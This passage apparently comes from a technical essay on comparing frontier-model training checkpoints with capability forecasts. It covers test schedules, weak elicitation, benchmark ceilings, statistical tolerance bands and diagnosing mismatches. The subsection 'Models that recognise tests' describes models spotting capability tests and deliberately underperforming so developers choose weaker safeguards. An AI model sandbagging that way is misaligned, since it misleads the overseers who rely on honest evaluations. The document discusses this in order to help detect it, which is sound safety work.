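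Effective compute is also an estimate. Suppose a developer believes its new methods are equivalent to doubling its compute, when they are really equivalent to quadrupling it. If it schedules a test for a fourfold increase in effective compute, it will run the test after doubling its actual compute, when the true increase is eightfold.

According to Barnett and Thiergart, each test supports an assumption that training can safely continue by some amount, and the next test has to come before training exceeds that amount. The amount depends on how close the model is to a danger threshold and how fast it is improving. A developer could therefore schedule tests at set fractions of the training run, then shorten the gaps whenever a score is high or the model gets closer to a threshold.

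Thorough tests take time as well as money. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but broken equipment and faulty tasks usually stretch the process to one or two weeks or more. If training in the invented example lasts 100 days and a full test takes 14, staff get the result for the halfway checkpoint when training is 64% complete. By then, the model's score would have risen from 43% to about 53%.

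Quick automated tests can fill the gap, although they reveal less than expert-led tests or trials on human participants. The Frontier Model Forum describes comparing a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. An early checkpoint that scores consistently lower than the older model probably doesn't need the expensive tests. This is a possible schedule for the invented developer:

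| Test | When | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on private text | Every saved checkpoint in pretraining | Minutes |
| Question sets with few-shot prompts | Every 5% of the run | Hours |
| Security tasks on a copy with short RL | At 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% | Up to two weeks |
| Expert-led hacking tests | At the end, or earlier if a quick test is far too high | Several weeks |

For the slower tests, staff should mark a random sample of the tasks first and report an early result with its larger standard error. Marking 100 of the 400 tasks would give a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough that a 12-point residual would look suspicious.

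METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on earlier trends. It also ran a few of its own tests over 10 working days, including an open-ended research task. Evaluators can use many benchmarks to place a model on a trend and a few harder tasks to find what the benchmarks miss.

### Weak elicitation

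Sampling error can raise or lower a score, but weak elicitation lowers it, so a model that is stronger than forecast can appear to match the forecast.

Refusals can hide a checkpoint's ability and are easy to overlook. Suppose the halfway checkpoint can solve 43% of the security tasks but has been trained to refuse a quarter of them, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. It will score about 32%, close to the projected 31%, even though its ability is well above the projection. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to distinguish such refusals from a lack of ability. The developer can count refusals separately or test a version of the model without safety training.

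Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model. Testers can have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training or permission to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the weights, and a government with enough money and skill might do better than the developer's own staff. The amount of testing effort needed therefore depends on who the safeguards are meant to stop.

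A fixed budget can also hide progress, since some models gain more than others from extra time and tokens. Testing at two or three budgets shows whether the score is still rising as the budget grows. If it is, the developer should treat the highest score as a minimum estimate of the model's capability, because an attacker might use a larger budget.

### Tests near their ceiling

A test can't distinguish between models that all score close to 100%, a problem that Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also describes. METR had this problem when measuring time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test set had only 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than 8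 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left too few harder tasks to measure the limit of its ability precisely.

The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article on METR's more recent work, reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. At that pace, the interval covers about 13 months of progress, so the test might not reveal that a checkpoint is half a year ahead of its projection.

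Adding hard tasks helps narrow the range of the estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks longer than 8 hours from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31. Adding such tasks also gets more expensive as models improve, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* discusses.

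By June 2026, even METR's hardest tasks could not establish an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5, which METR ran on 38 of them (METR, 2026). The results were consistent with progress roughly on trend, and a little extra evidence from Anthropic supported that reading. The extra evidence mattered because a score near the ceiling can also be consistent with progress far above trend.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Faisal, the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but most of the human times in the new task set are estimates. METR also added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed AI tests for METR's research, and staff judged none of the designs good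 enough to use. Models have plenty of room to improve on these tasks, but there are too few of them to forecast how fast that improvement will come.

Errors in the human times matter less for the comparison with the forecast than for the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a consistent error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times change by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If a developer uses the same human times for the projection and the measurement, much of any consistent error should cancel out.

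But equal ratios between horizons don't always mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A checkpoint with twice its projected horizon is therefore more surprising at some horizon lengths than at others.

Broad sets of tests can also saturate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes running OpenAI's model on 37 benchmarks without letting it write out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of them, and its estimated time horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour.

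### Models that recognise tests

A model might also do badly on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that recognises a test of its hacking ability and underperforms so that its developer chooses security that is too weak. Better tools and larger budgets might not reveal the full ability of a model that is deliberately holding back.

Models already have some of what this would require. In November 2026, METR published work by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, who had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that the setting looked fake or that the task was a trap. This doesn't show that models underperform on capability tests or can reliably tell them from ordinary work, but developers can no longer assume that a model doesn't know which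 kind of test it is taking.

Fine-tuning may bring out a hidden ability if people can supply examples of good performance, such as attacks on known software flaws. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this fails for superhuman abilities, since nobody can supply the examples. Underperformance is probably less of a worry for a raw pretraining checkpoint, which mostly continues text, than for a model after RL, which has learned to pursue goals over many steps. A developer can compare scores from the two stages, although a lower score after RL could also come from refusals or damage from the training.

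Staff can make test tasks resemble ordinary work and record how often the model mentions being tested. A model may notice a test without mentioning it, so a low count doesn't show that it was unaware. But if the count rises sharply from one checkpoint to the next, the later score is less trustworthy, even if it still matches the projection.

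## Setting the width of the band

Even a fair measurement will rarely match the projection exactly, so the developer has to decide before the run how large a difference counts as ordinary. In the first section's example, staff investigated a miss of more than 4 points and stopped training at 8. Those limits were arbitrary, and both are too tight for realistic errors.

Suppose the same developer starts a new run with eight scheduled checks. For one check, it forecasts a score of 40% on its 400 security tasks, and the checkpoint scores 52%. Whether the 12-point gap is surprising depends on how far such forecasts usually miss and how much scores on the test vary. Ordinary statistics can turn those two quantities into limits for the band.

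### Which interval to use

Statisticians have several kinds of interval, and picking the wrong one can make a band far too narrow. In *Coverage Intervals*, Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021) calculated the main kinds from the same 16 measurements of the iron content of a powdered ore. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplies bottles of this ore as a reference material with a known composition. The measurements averaged 67.10% iron, with a standard deviation of 0.47.

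| Interval | What it should contain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | The average iron content of all the bottles | 66.85% to 67.35% |
| 95% prediction interval | The iron content of one more bottle | 66.07% to 68.14% |
| Tolerance interval, 95% confidence | The iron content of at least 90% of the bottles | 65.95% to 68.25% |

More measurements would shrink the confidence interval towards a single point, because it concerns only the average. They would not shrink the prediction interval much, because one bottle can still differ from the next. The prediction interval is

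average ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*m*)

where *s* is the standard deviation, *m* is the number of measurements, and *t* is a multiplier that depends on *m* (2.131 for 16 measurements). The 1 under the square root is the variation of the new bottle, and 1/*m* is the uncertainty about the average. Leaving out the 1 gives the confidence interval.

Despite its name, the tolerance band in this check should be a prediction interval, because the developer is comparing one new score with a forecast. A confidence interval for the fitted curve describes the average result of many identical runs, so a healthy run would often fall outside it. A statistical tolerance interval suits a claim about many future results, such as a single band that should hold for most of a developer's runs over several years.

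Research on scaling laws often reports intervals that cover only uncertainty in the fit. *M3* (2026), a paper on a model trained on financial market data, fits a scaling law to 20 losses and then refits it to 2,000 simulated versions of them. The resulting 90% interval for the loss that no amount of training removes runs from 5.07 to 5.53. The paper acknowledges that its intervals leave out the variation between repeated runs, because it has only one result for each combination of model size and data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) reanalyses one public collection in which repeats of the same run typically differed by about 0.03 in loss, but by 0.17 to 0.36 in three of 18 cases.

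A fit can also be wrong even when it is stable under resampling. Bryant and Liu fitted the usual formula for loss to small image-recognition networks, using 200 resampled versions of the data, and predicted the results of runs that used more compute. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.4, and that figure barely changed between refits. The formula had the wrong shape for networks that see a small data set many times, and resampling could not have revealed this.

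### Adding up the errors

The developer's past forecasts have missed with a standard deviation of 4 points. The choice of tasks adds a sampling error of 2.4 points, and scores move by about 1.5 points between neighbouring checkpoints. If these errors are unrelated, their squares add up:

√(4² + 2.4² + 1.5²) = 4.9 points

About 95% of normally distributed errors fall within 1.96 standard deviations, which is 9.6 points here. The band therefore runs from 30.4% to 49.6%, and 52% is outside it. If the run were healthy and the forecast sound, a miss of 12 points or more would happen about 1.4% of the time. Chance alone would have caused false alarms in about 41% of checks under the old 4-point limit and about 10% under the old 8-point limit.

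The figure of 4 points has to exclude sampling error and checkpoint noise, which are added separately. Past residuals already contain both because they come from real tests. If the developer's past residuals had a standard deviation of 4.9 points, adding the two errors again would make the band too wide. Published average errors also have to be converted to standard deviations. The model-ladder study's errors averaged about 4 points in size, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points if they are normally distributed.

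The width should also depend on how far the forecast extrapolates. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that when the exponent of a scaling law is uncertain, the error in the forecast grows with the logarithm of the distance from the small runs. If the exponent is off by 0.01 and the curve is right at the largest small run, the removable part of the loss will be off by 2.3% after a tenfold extrapolation and 4.7% after a hundredfold one. In the earlier example of a 10-billion-parameter model, an error of 4.7% would change the projected score by about 1.4 points. Uncertainty about the irreducible loss adds to this error. A developer's past errors on tenfold extrapolations therefore don't justify using the same band for a hundredfold one.

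### Eight chances of a false alarm

A 95% band gives a false alarm in 5% of checks. Over eight independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. A developer that halted training at every alarm would halt about a third of its healthy runs.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of checks. Each check then has a 0.625% chance of a false alarm, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.73 and the limit from 9.6 points to 13.4. The developer rounds this up to 13.5 and uses both limits:

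| Limit | Distance from projection | Range | False alarm at one check | False alarm in eight checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9.6 points | 30.4% to 49.6% | 5% | 34% |
| Action | 13.5 points | 26.5% to 53.5% | 0.6% | About 5% |

The score of 52% triggers a warning, so someone has to look for the cause while training continues. A false warning takes a few days of staff time, so the developer can tolerate one in every three runs.

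Testing more abilities raises the chance of a false warning, just as testing more often does. With four measures at each of eight checkpoints, the developer makes 32 comparisons, and the chance of at least one false warning rises to 81% if the comparisons are independent. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% for the whole run, the developer would have to widen the action limit to about 15.5 points, and would then miss more real departures from the forecast. A developer could instead give the strictest limits to the few measures that matter most for safety and use the rest only for warnings.

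### Errors that last the whole run

The checks within a run aren't independent. All eight projections come from the same fitted curve, so if the curve rises too slowly, every later score will tend to be above its projection. The tasks are also the same each time, so an unlucky selection will affect every checkpoint.

In the example, forecast error accounts for two-thirds of the variance (16 out of 24). If that error is the same at every check and the rest is independent, the residuals at any two checks have a correlation of 0.67. The chance of at least one false warning in eight checks is then about 20%, compared with 34% if the residuals were independent, so the corrected action limit is somewhat cautious. But a second warning soon after the first is weaker evidence than it looks, since one bad forecast could have caused both. Rerunning the test has limited value because even a perfect measurement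 would leave the 4 points of forecast error, and the warning limit would only fall from 9.6 points to 7.8.

A run can also drift away from its projection without any single score crossing a limit. A *cumulative-sum chart*, a tool from factory quality control, can catch this by adding up the residuals. To stop ordinary noise from building up, staff subtract a small allowance at each check, and they never let the total fall below zero. A common choice is an allowance of half a standard deviation and an alarm at four, which here means 2.5 points and 20 points. In a different run, the chart might look like this:

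| Check | Residual | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | +4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | +6 | 5 |
| 5 | +5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | +7 | 12 |
| 7 | +6 | 15.5 |
| 8 | +8 | 21 |

No residual reaches the warning limit, but the total passes 20 at the last check. Staff keep a second total for scores that are too low.

If errors are independent, as these settings assume, fewer than one healthy run in twenty would set off an alarm. With the shared forecast error in the example, about one in four would, because an ordinary bad forecast looks exactly like drift. To bring the false alarm rate back to 5%, the developer would have to raise the alarm threshold from 20 points to roughly 46, and the run in the table would then pass. The chart would still catch a steady excess of 8.5 points, which the warning limit would probably miss at any one check.

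To detect a change partway through training, the developer can subtract the average of the first few residuals from each later one before adding those up. This removes most of the shared error and lets staff use a tighter alarm threshold. The method suits the loss, which staff can measure at every saved checkpoint, and it might have helped with the faulty run in which Bergsma and colleagues traced a drift to a restart at 60% of training. But a run that was wrong from the start will look normal, so staff should also keep the chart of unadjusted residuals.

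### Too few past runs

The calculation so far treats the standard deviation of 4.9 points as known. A developer may have trained only a handful of models large enough to be comparable, and a standard deviation estimated from so few errors could easily be far too small.

Suppose the 4.9 comes from five earlier residuals. In the prediction formula, *t* is 2.776 for five measurements and √(1 + 1/5) is 1.095, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.04. The 95% band widens to about 15 points either way, from 25% to 55%. This assumes the five residuals averaged zero; if they didn't, the developer should shift the band by their average. A tolerance interval meant to hold 95% of future scores with 95% confidence would be nearly useless, because it would run from about 15% to 65%.

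With a band of 25% to 55%, the score of 52% would not cause a warning. The developer could still reasonably keep the warning limit at 9.6 points. A sound forecast would then set off a false warning about 15% of the time instead of 5%, which is tolerable when a warning only starts an inquiry. Widening the action limit is easier to defend, because a false halt is more disruptive than a false warning.

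The multiplier of 3.04 also assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, and five errors are too few to check this. *Conformal prediction* doesn't need that assumption. If the new error is as likely to be the largest as any of the *n* past errors, it exceeds them all with a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). With five past errors, a band that extends by the largest of them on either side of the forecast will therefore contain the new score 5 times out of 6, or 83%.

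*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) gives the general rule. For a 95% band, the developer sorts its *n* past errors by size, ignoring the sign, and uses the one in position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 19 errors, that is position 19, the largest. With 18, the rule still gives position 19, which doesn't exist, so the developer needs at least 19 errors. A band whose upper and lower edges are set separately needs more data. Stoudt and colleagues note that the range from the lowest to the highest of their 16 iron measurements is only an 88% (15/17) prediction interval. By the same reasoning, a 95% interval would take 39 measurements.

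The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of past errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that a band from any one set will cover somewhat more or less than its target, and suggests that 1,000 past results are enough for most purposes. For smaller sets, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) calculates the minimum coverage that a band will reach with a chosen confidence. If the developer uses the largest of 19 errors to set the band, it can be 95% confident only that the band will hold at least 85% of future scores. To be equally confident of at least 95% coverage, it would need 59 errors.

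Few developers have 19 comparable errors, let alone 59. The errors from 20 checkpoints of one run don't count as 20 separate errors, because one bad curve can make all of them wrong. A developer can collect more errors by backtesting on its smaller runs, but their usefulness depends on which runs it holds out. *M3* leaves out each of five model sizes in turn and predicts its losses from the other four. For the three middle sizes, this is interpolation, which is easier than predicting the losses of a larger model. Bryant and Liu held out the most expensive runs instead, which is closer to the developer's real problem. In a second set of tests, they held out the runs with the most data. Their formula beat the older ones in 16 of the 18 comparisons across both sets, and they cite the two exceptions as a reason to attach a conformal band to any fitted law.

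Even then, the next large model will differ from every model in the backtest in size and probably in method. The developer therefore can't assume that the new forecast error will be like the old ones, and no formula can correct for this. The developer has to judge how much wider to make the band and write down why.

### Bands learned from public models

Another way to deal with the shortage is to use models that other companies have released. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) used 285 public models from 170 families, which are groups of models with a similar design and training method. They assume that each family has four hidden skills, which grow with the size of the model and its training data. They tie these skills to tests of maths, instruction following, common sense and logic. To forecast a score, they repeatedly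 draw plausible values for the family's skills and the formula's constants, and simulate a result from each draw. The middle 95% of the simulated scores is the prediction interval.

The method was tested on models left out of the fit, such as Llama 3 70B, though the fit included smaller models from the same family. Nearly all the real scores on the 12 benchmarks fell inside the intervals. The paper gives no exact rate, and with only about ten test models it would be hard to tell whether the intervals cover 95% of scores or 90%. The intervals were widest for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. Scores on these two tests don't rise steadily with model size.

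When Cai and colleagues fixed the skills and constants at their average values, the intervals stayed almost as wide. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the scatter of individual scores around the curve, which a confidence interval for the curve leaves out. Fitting the same curve to more models would not narrow the bands much. Letting the scatter depend on a model's size and data narrowed some intervals and widened others.

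The method has weaknesses a developer should know before copying it. In a separate comparison, its central forecasts were off by about 7 points on average, while a simpler law using only the family and the training computation was off by about 5. Cai and colleagues also ran simulations in which their assumptions were exactly true. Most of the 95% confidence intervals for the constants contained the true value about as often as they should, but one contained it only 53% of the time.

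A developer worried about safety may care more about how capable the model could be than about its most likely score. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) directly estimate this upper limit as the score that 98% of finished models stay below for a given amount of pretraining computation. They assume that the limit follows an S-shaped curve as computation grows. For 10²⁴ operations, it is 54% on a set of hard maths problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

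They fit the curve with *pinball loss*, which penalises errors unequally. For a boundary at 98%, it penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for being one point too low as for being one point too high, so the curve ends up near the top of the data. They then fitted curves to older models and tested those curves on models from the next few months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Only 2% of models are meant to score above the boundary, so an error of 2 points could mean that twice as many do.

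On maths, more of the newer models exceeded the boundary than intended. For models with 13 billion parameters, a related analysis puts the boundary at 3% for the earliest models in the data and 94% for the latest. An upper edge based on the older models would have been far too low for the latest ones, which is a strong reason not to treat any upper edge as a physical limit. Zhang and colleagues also tested their curves only within the range of computation they had already seen, but a developer training its largest model so far has to forecast beyond that range.

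Both studies deal with finished models. The closest published example of a band for later checkpoints comes from Hu and colleagues' neural network. Without the token probabilities, its 80% ranges were almost as reliable and contained 74.6% of the scores. But the network needs data from the start of a run to forecast the rest, so nobody could have set those ranges before training.

### Percentage points, log-odds and computation

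A band of 9.6 points either way makes sense around 40% but not around 5%, where its lower edge would be negative. Scores near 0% or 100% also move less for the same change in ability. One solution is to set the band in *log-odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a score of *p*. Zhang and colleagues use this scale to compare scores on two maths tests. A rise from 2% to 4% is almost as large on this scale as one from 10% to 20%, which fits Todd's remark about his FrontierMath forecast.

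To convert a small error to log-odds, the developer divides it by *p*(1 − *p*). At 40%, the forecast error of 4 points becomes 0.167 and the checkpoint noise becomes 0.063. If those two stay the same on the new scale, and the developer recalculates the sampling error for 400 tasks at each score, the 95% bands are:

| Projection | Band in percentage points | Band in log-odds, converted back |
|---|---|---|
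| 5% | −4.6% to 14.6% | 2.9% to 8.5% |
| 40% | 30.4% to 49.6% | 30.8% to 49.9% |
| 90% | 80.4% to 99.6% | 84.8% to 93.6% |

For a forecast of 40%, a band set in percentage points is almost the same as one set in log-odds. For a forecast of 5%, a score of 12% would be inside the percentage-point band but far outside the log-odds band, which stops at 8.5%. Log-odds are usually the better scale, but the developer should use backtests to check that its forecast errors in log-odds are about the same size for low and high forecasts. If an ability might appear suddenly, a band that stops at 8.5% is too narrow.

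The developer can also express a residual as a difference in computation. Suppose the log-odds on the security tasks rise by 0.6 each time computation doubles. The gap between 40% and 52% is 0.49 in log-odds, or about 0.8 doublings, so the checkpoint performs like one trained with 1.75 times as much computation. The 95% band runs from 0.63 to 1.6 times the planned amount. Converting residuals this way makes different tests easier to compare and shows roughly how far ahead of the forecast the model is. The conversion works badly when scores hardly change with scale. If the log-odds rose by only 0.1 per doubling, the same 12-point gap would correspond to almost 30 times as much computation, and most of that figure would be noise.

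### The cost of each mistake

A limit that rarely causes false alarms will miss more real problems. If a model were truly 15 points ahead of its projection, errors in the test would keep its score inside the action limit about 30% of the time, and inside the warning limit about 3% of the time.

The conventional 5% doesn't account for the cost of these mistakes. Suppose a needless halt costs $5 million and missing a real jump in ability does $100 million of damage. Halting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real jump is above 5/105, or about 5%. The match with the conventional 5% is a coincidence, because that figure is the chance of an extreme score when nothing is wrong.

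To estimate the chance of a real jump, the developer has to guess how common jumps are. Suppose they affect 2% of checkpoints and add 15 points. A score 12 points above the projection is about 17 times as likely with a jump as without one, which raises the chance of a jump from 2% to about 25%. With these figures, the developer should halt at a score of 52%, and the best action limit would be about 9 points. The limit of 13.5 points would be right only if a missed jump were about as bad as a needless halt.

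These inputs are guesses, so a developer may prefer a limit that doesn't depend on them. But a developer that keeps the action limit at 13.5 points should investigate warnings quickly, because a score between the warning and action limits can easily be a real jump. Quick investigation can catch many of the jumps that the wider action limit would miss.

A low score may mean wasted money, while a high one may mean that safeguards will be late. The developer can therefore divide its 5% unevenly, with 4% for scores that are too high and 1% for scores that are too low. Over eight checks, this moves the upper action limit in to 12.6 points above the forecast and the lower one out to 14.8 points below it. The score of 52% still causes only a warning, but it is now less than a point from the upper limit.

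### When the band is too wide to help

A developer that forecasts badly needs a wide band, so it will get fewer alarms than a developer that forecasts well. When the 95% band was based on five past forecast errors instead of many, it became wide enough to include the score of 52%. The model hadn't changed, but the developer was less able to tell whether the model was ahead of the forecast.

Forecasts of AI progress often have very wide ranges. Pimpale and colleagues' range for RE-Bench, for example, spanned almost eight years, so very early and very late dates would both have counted as expected.

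Pinball loss can discourage developers from widening their bands to avoid a miss, because it scores width as well as accuracy. For the two edges of a 95% band, the penalty is 2.5% of the band's width when the score falls inside. That is 0.48 for the example's band and 0.75 for the wider one, from 25% to 55%. The penalty is much larger when the score falls outside, and a score of 52% would give the narrower band a penalty of 2.9. Over many forecasts, a developer gets the lowest total penalty by stating the range it really believes.

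Before the run, the developer should also check whether the band includes any score that would change its plans, such as one that would require stronger safeguards. If it does, the developer can't carry on as before just because a result falls inside the band. It can try to narrow the band with a larger ladder or more tasks. Otherwise, it has to prepare for a score at the top of the band.

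## Finding the cause of a mismatch and revising the forecast

The invented developer's model scored 52% on the security tasks, against a forecast of 40%. This triggered a warning, so staff have to look for the cause while training continues. If they find a fault in the test, the forecast may still be good. If they find a fault in the training run, they may have to return to an earlier checkpoint and fix the fault. If they find neither, the forecast was probably too low, and later projections from the same curve may be too.

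Before the run, staff should agree on the order in which they will check possible causes of a mismatch. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks and leave the forecast until last, because refitting the curve can make any score look normal, and staff who started by refitting it might never find a bug.

### The order of inquiry

The quickest check is to repeat the test on the same checkpoint. On a fixed set of 400 tasks, chance should move the score by only a point or two, so a second result near 40% would suggest broken tools or wrong settings in one of the two tests. Staff should also retest an older model whose score they already know. If it used to solve 30% of the tasks and now solves 41%, the test has changed in some way. A change in how staff process the results can cause a mismatch by itself. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks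 raises models' time horizons by 28–47%. A developer that made this change after the forecast but before the measurement would find a large mismatch even if the model were exactly as capable as forecast.

The next causes to check are leaked and broken tasks. Suppose 100 of the 400 tasks were in the training data, and the checkpoint solves 85% of those but only 41% of the rest. Its overall score is 52%, and nearly all of the residual comes from the leak. Staff can search the training data for the tasks, but they may miss reworded copies, so it's safer to write some new tasks of the same kind and compare the checkpoint's scores on the old and new tasks.

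Leaks affect loss too. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov avoids them by measuring loss only on text newer than any of the models' training data. OpenAI's use of its own unpublished code serves the same purpose.

Broken tasks can lower or raise a score. A missing file can make a task impossible, and a faulty marking program may accept a wrong answer. Staff should therefore read a sample of the successes as well as the failures.

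If the test turns out to be sound, staff compare the run's data, learning rate and any restarts with the plan. The data deserve the closest attention. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public data sets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their models used at most 10¹⁹ operations, which is tiny by current standards, but the result suggests that an unplanned change in the data could easily change a score.

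Patel and Han judged the models on ten benchmarks because loss on a fixed text doesn't fairly compare models trained on different data. A developer faces the same problem if its data mixture changes. If the new mixture contains more code, loss on private code may fall even though the model has improved at little else.

Staff can then test the checkpoints just before and after the mismatch. If only one checkpoint scores high, the cause is probably noise. If the score rises suddenly and stays up, staff should look for something that changed in the run at that point. They can also compare scores on related skills. If general coding scores match their forecast and only the hacking score is high, leaked test problems or a batch of security text in the training data is a more likely cause than a general gain.

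Staff should question the forecast only after that. Even a careful forecast from small models can fail, because some methods help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example involving *mixture of experts*, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. Using this design might help a small run as much as multiplying its computation by 1.1, and a large run as much as multiplying it by 4. Tests on a ladder of small models would reveal only the first gain. If the log-odds on the security tasks rise by 0.6 with each doubling of computation, as in the previous section, the missing factor of 3.6 would raise the score from the projected 40% to 67%. Davidson guesses that companies remeasure their progress every few months, and a developer that did this at growing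 scales would make a smaller error.

Staff should test a plausible cause before accepting it as the explanation. Before removing a suspected fault, they should write down the score they expect without it. In the leak example, they would expect about 41% on new tasks. If the checkpoint scores 50% on them, the leak was real but explains little of the gap.

The same order applies when a score is 12 points too low. A checkpoint that can solve 40% of the tasks will score 28% if its tools crash on three tasks in ten, so a developer worried about hacking should not assume the low score is good news. A low score can also be an early sign of a faulty run, which costs more to repair the longer it goes on. Staff should count crashes, refusals and unfinished tasks, try better tools, and check whether the loss is also worse than forecast. Until then, the developer has no good reason to lower its projection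 or delay any safeguards.

### Comparing the loss with the scores

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on tools, refusals or the RL stage, so comparing it with the test scores can rule out many causes quickly:

| | Scores on their path | Scores off their path |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on its path | The run is healthy, or weak elicitation is hiding a stronger model | Too high: leaked tasks, more effective RL or better tools. Too low: refusals, broken tools or too small a token budget |
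| Loss off its path | The text for measuring loss has little to do with the tasks, the model splits text differently, or two errors in the forecast cancel out | Both better than forecast: better data, or a method that helps most at large scale. Both worse: a bug, damaged data or a wrong learning rate |

If the loss is better than forecast and the scores are worse, staff should suspect the elicitation first.

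Scores often diverge from the forecast even when the loss matches its forecast. Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 is an extreme case, with a gap of 22 index points at about the same loss. To see how common this is, Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the loss of its pretrained version. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open models improved overall.

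If the same is true of a developer's own models, a projection that uses a year-old curve to convert loss to index scores will be about 7 points too low, even if the loss forecast is perfect. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models.

### OpenAI's faster-falling loss

OpenAI's recent models broke from the earlier trend in loss, but not from the trends in Epoch's and METR's capability indices. In February 2026, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimated that the loss trend had sped up sevenfold, from 0.022 a year to 0.156, by fitting two connected lines to the losses of successive OpenAI models, excluding one unreleased model. METR now puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

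These models differ in size, data and methods, and Cotra and colleagues plot them by release date. Within a single run, the developer knows how much computation and which data went into each checkpoint. The sevenfold speedup therefore doesn't show how fast loss should fall between checkpoints. But the possible explanations have close equivalents within a run, and similar evidence can distinguish between them.

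gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the explanation to beat is a backlog. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, came a model called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could also draw on computing power it hadn't yet put to use. About five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, and outsiders think the largest runs take three or four, so there was time to scale up again.

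The older losses fit this explanation. Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If the whole fall in loss since late 2022 had been spread evenly, it would have been roughly 0.05 a year. On gw's account, the loss should eventually fall more slowly again as the backlog runs out. A developer can also create a small backlog by saving up new methods and introducing them all in one run, and a projection based on the previous run would then be too low.

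Extra computation is the easiest part of this account to test. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation. If the old and new models fell on one curve, computation would be enough to explain the break. If the new models fell below the old models' curve, better methods or data must have contributed. OpenAI's chart gives only dates, but a developer can make this comparison for its own checkpoints.

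A more worrying possibility is that AI is speeding up the research itself. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, probably mostly because of AI, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

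A pilot experiment also suggests this. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to speed up a fine-tuning program with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The experiment covered only one engineering task, though, and faster programming doesn't always mean faster research.

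nostalgebraist, who suspects that RL caused Anthropic's speedup, adds that coding agents were too weak to have helped much with OpenAI's similar speedup in 2024. That argument concerns capability scores, however, and RL doesn't change pretraining loss. For OpenAI's loss, the difficulty is one of size. Even if AI had doubled the speed of OpenAI's research, that would account for only part of a speedup of four times or more.

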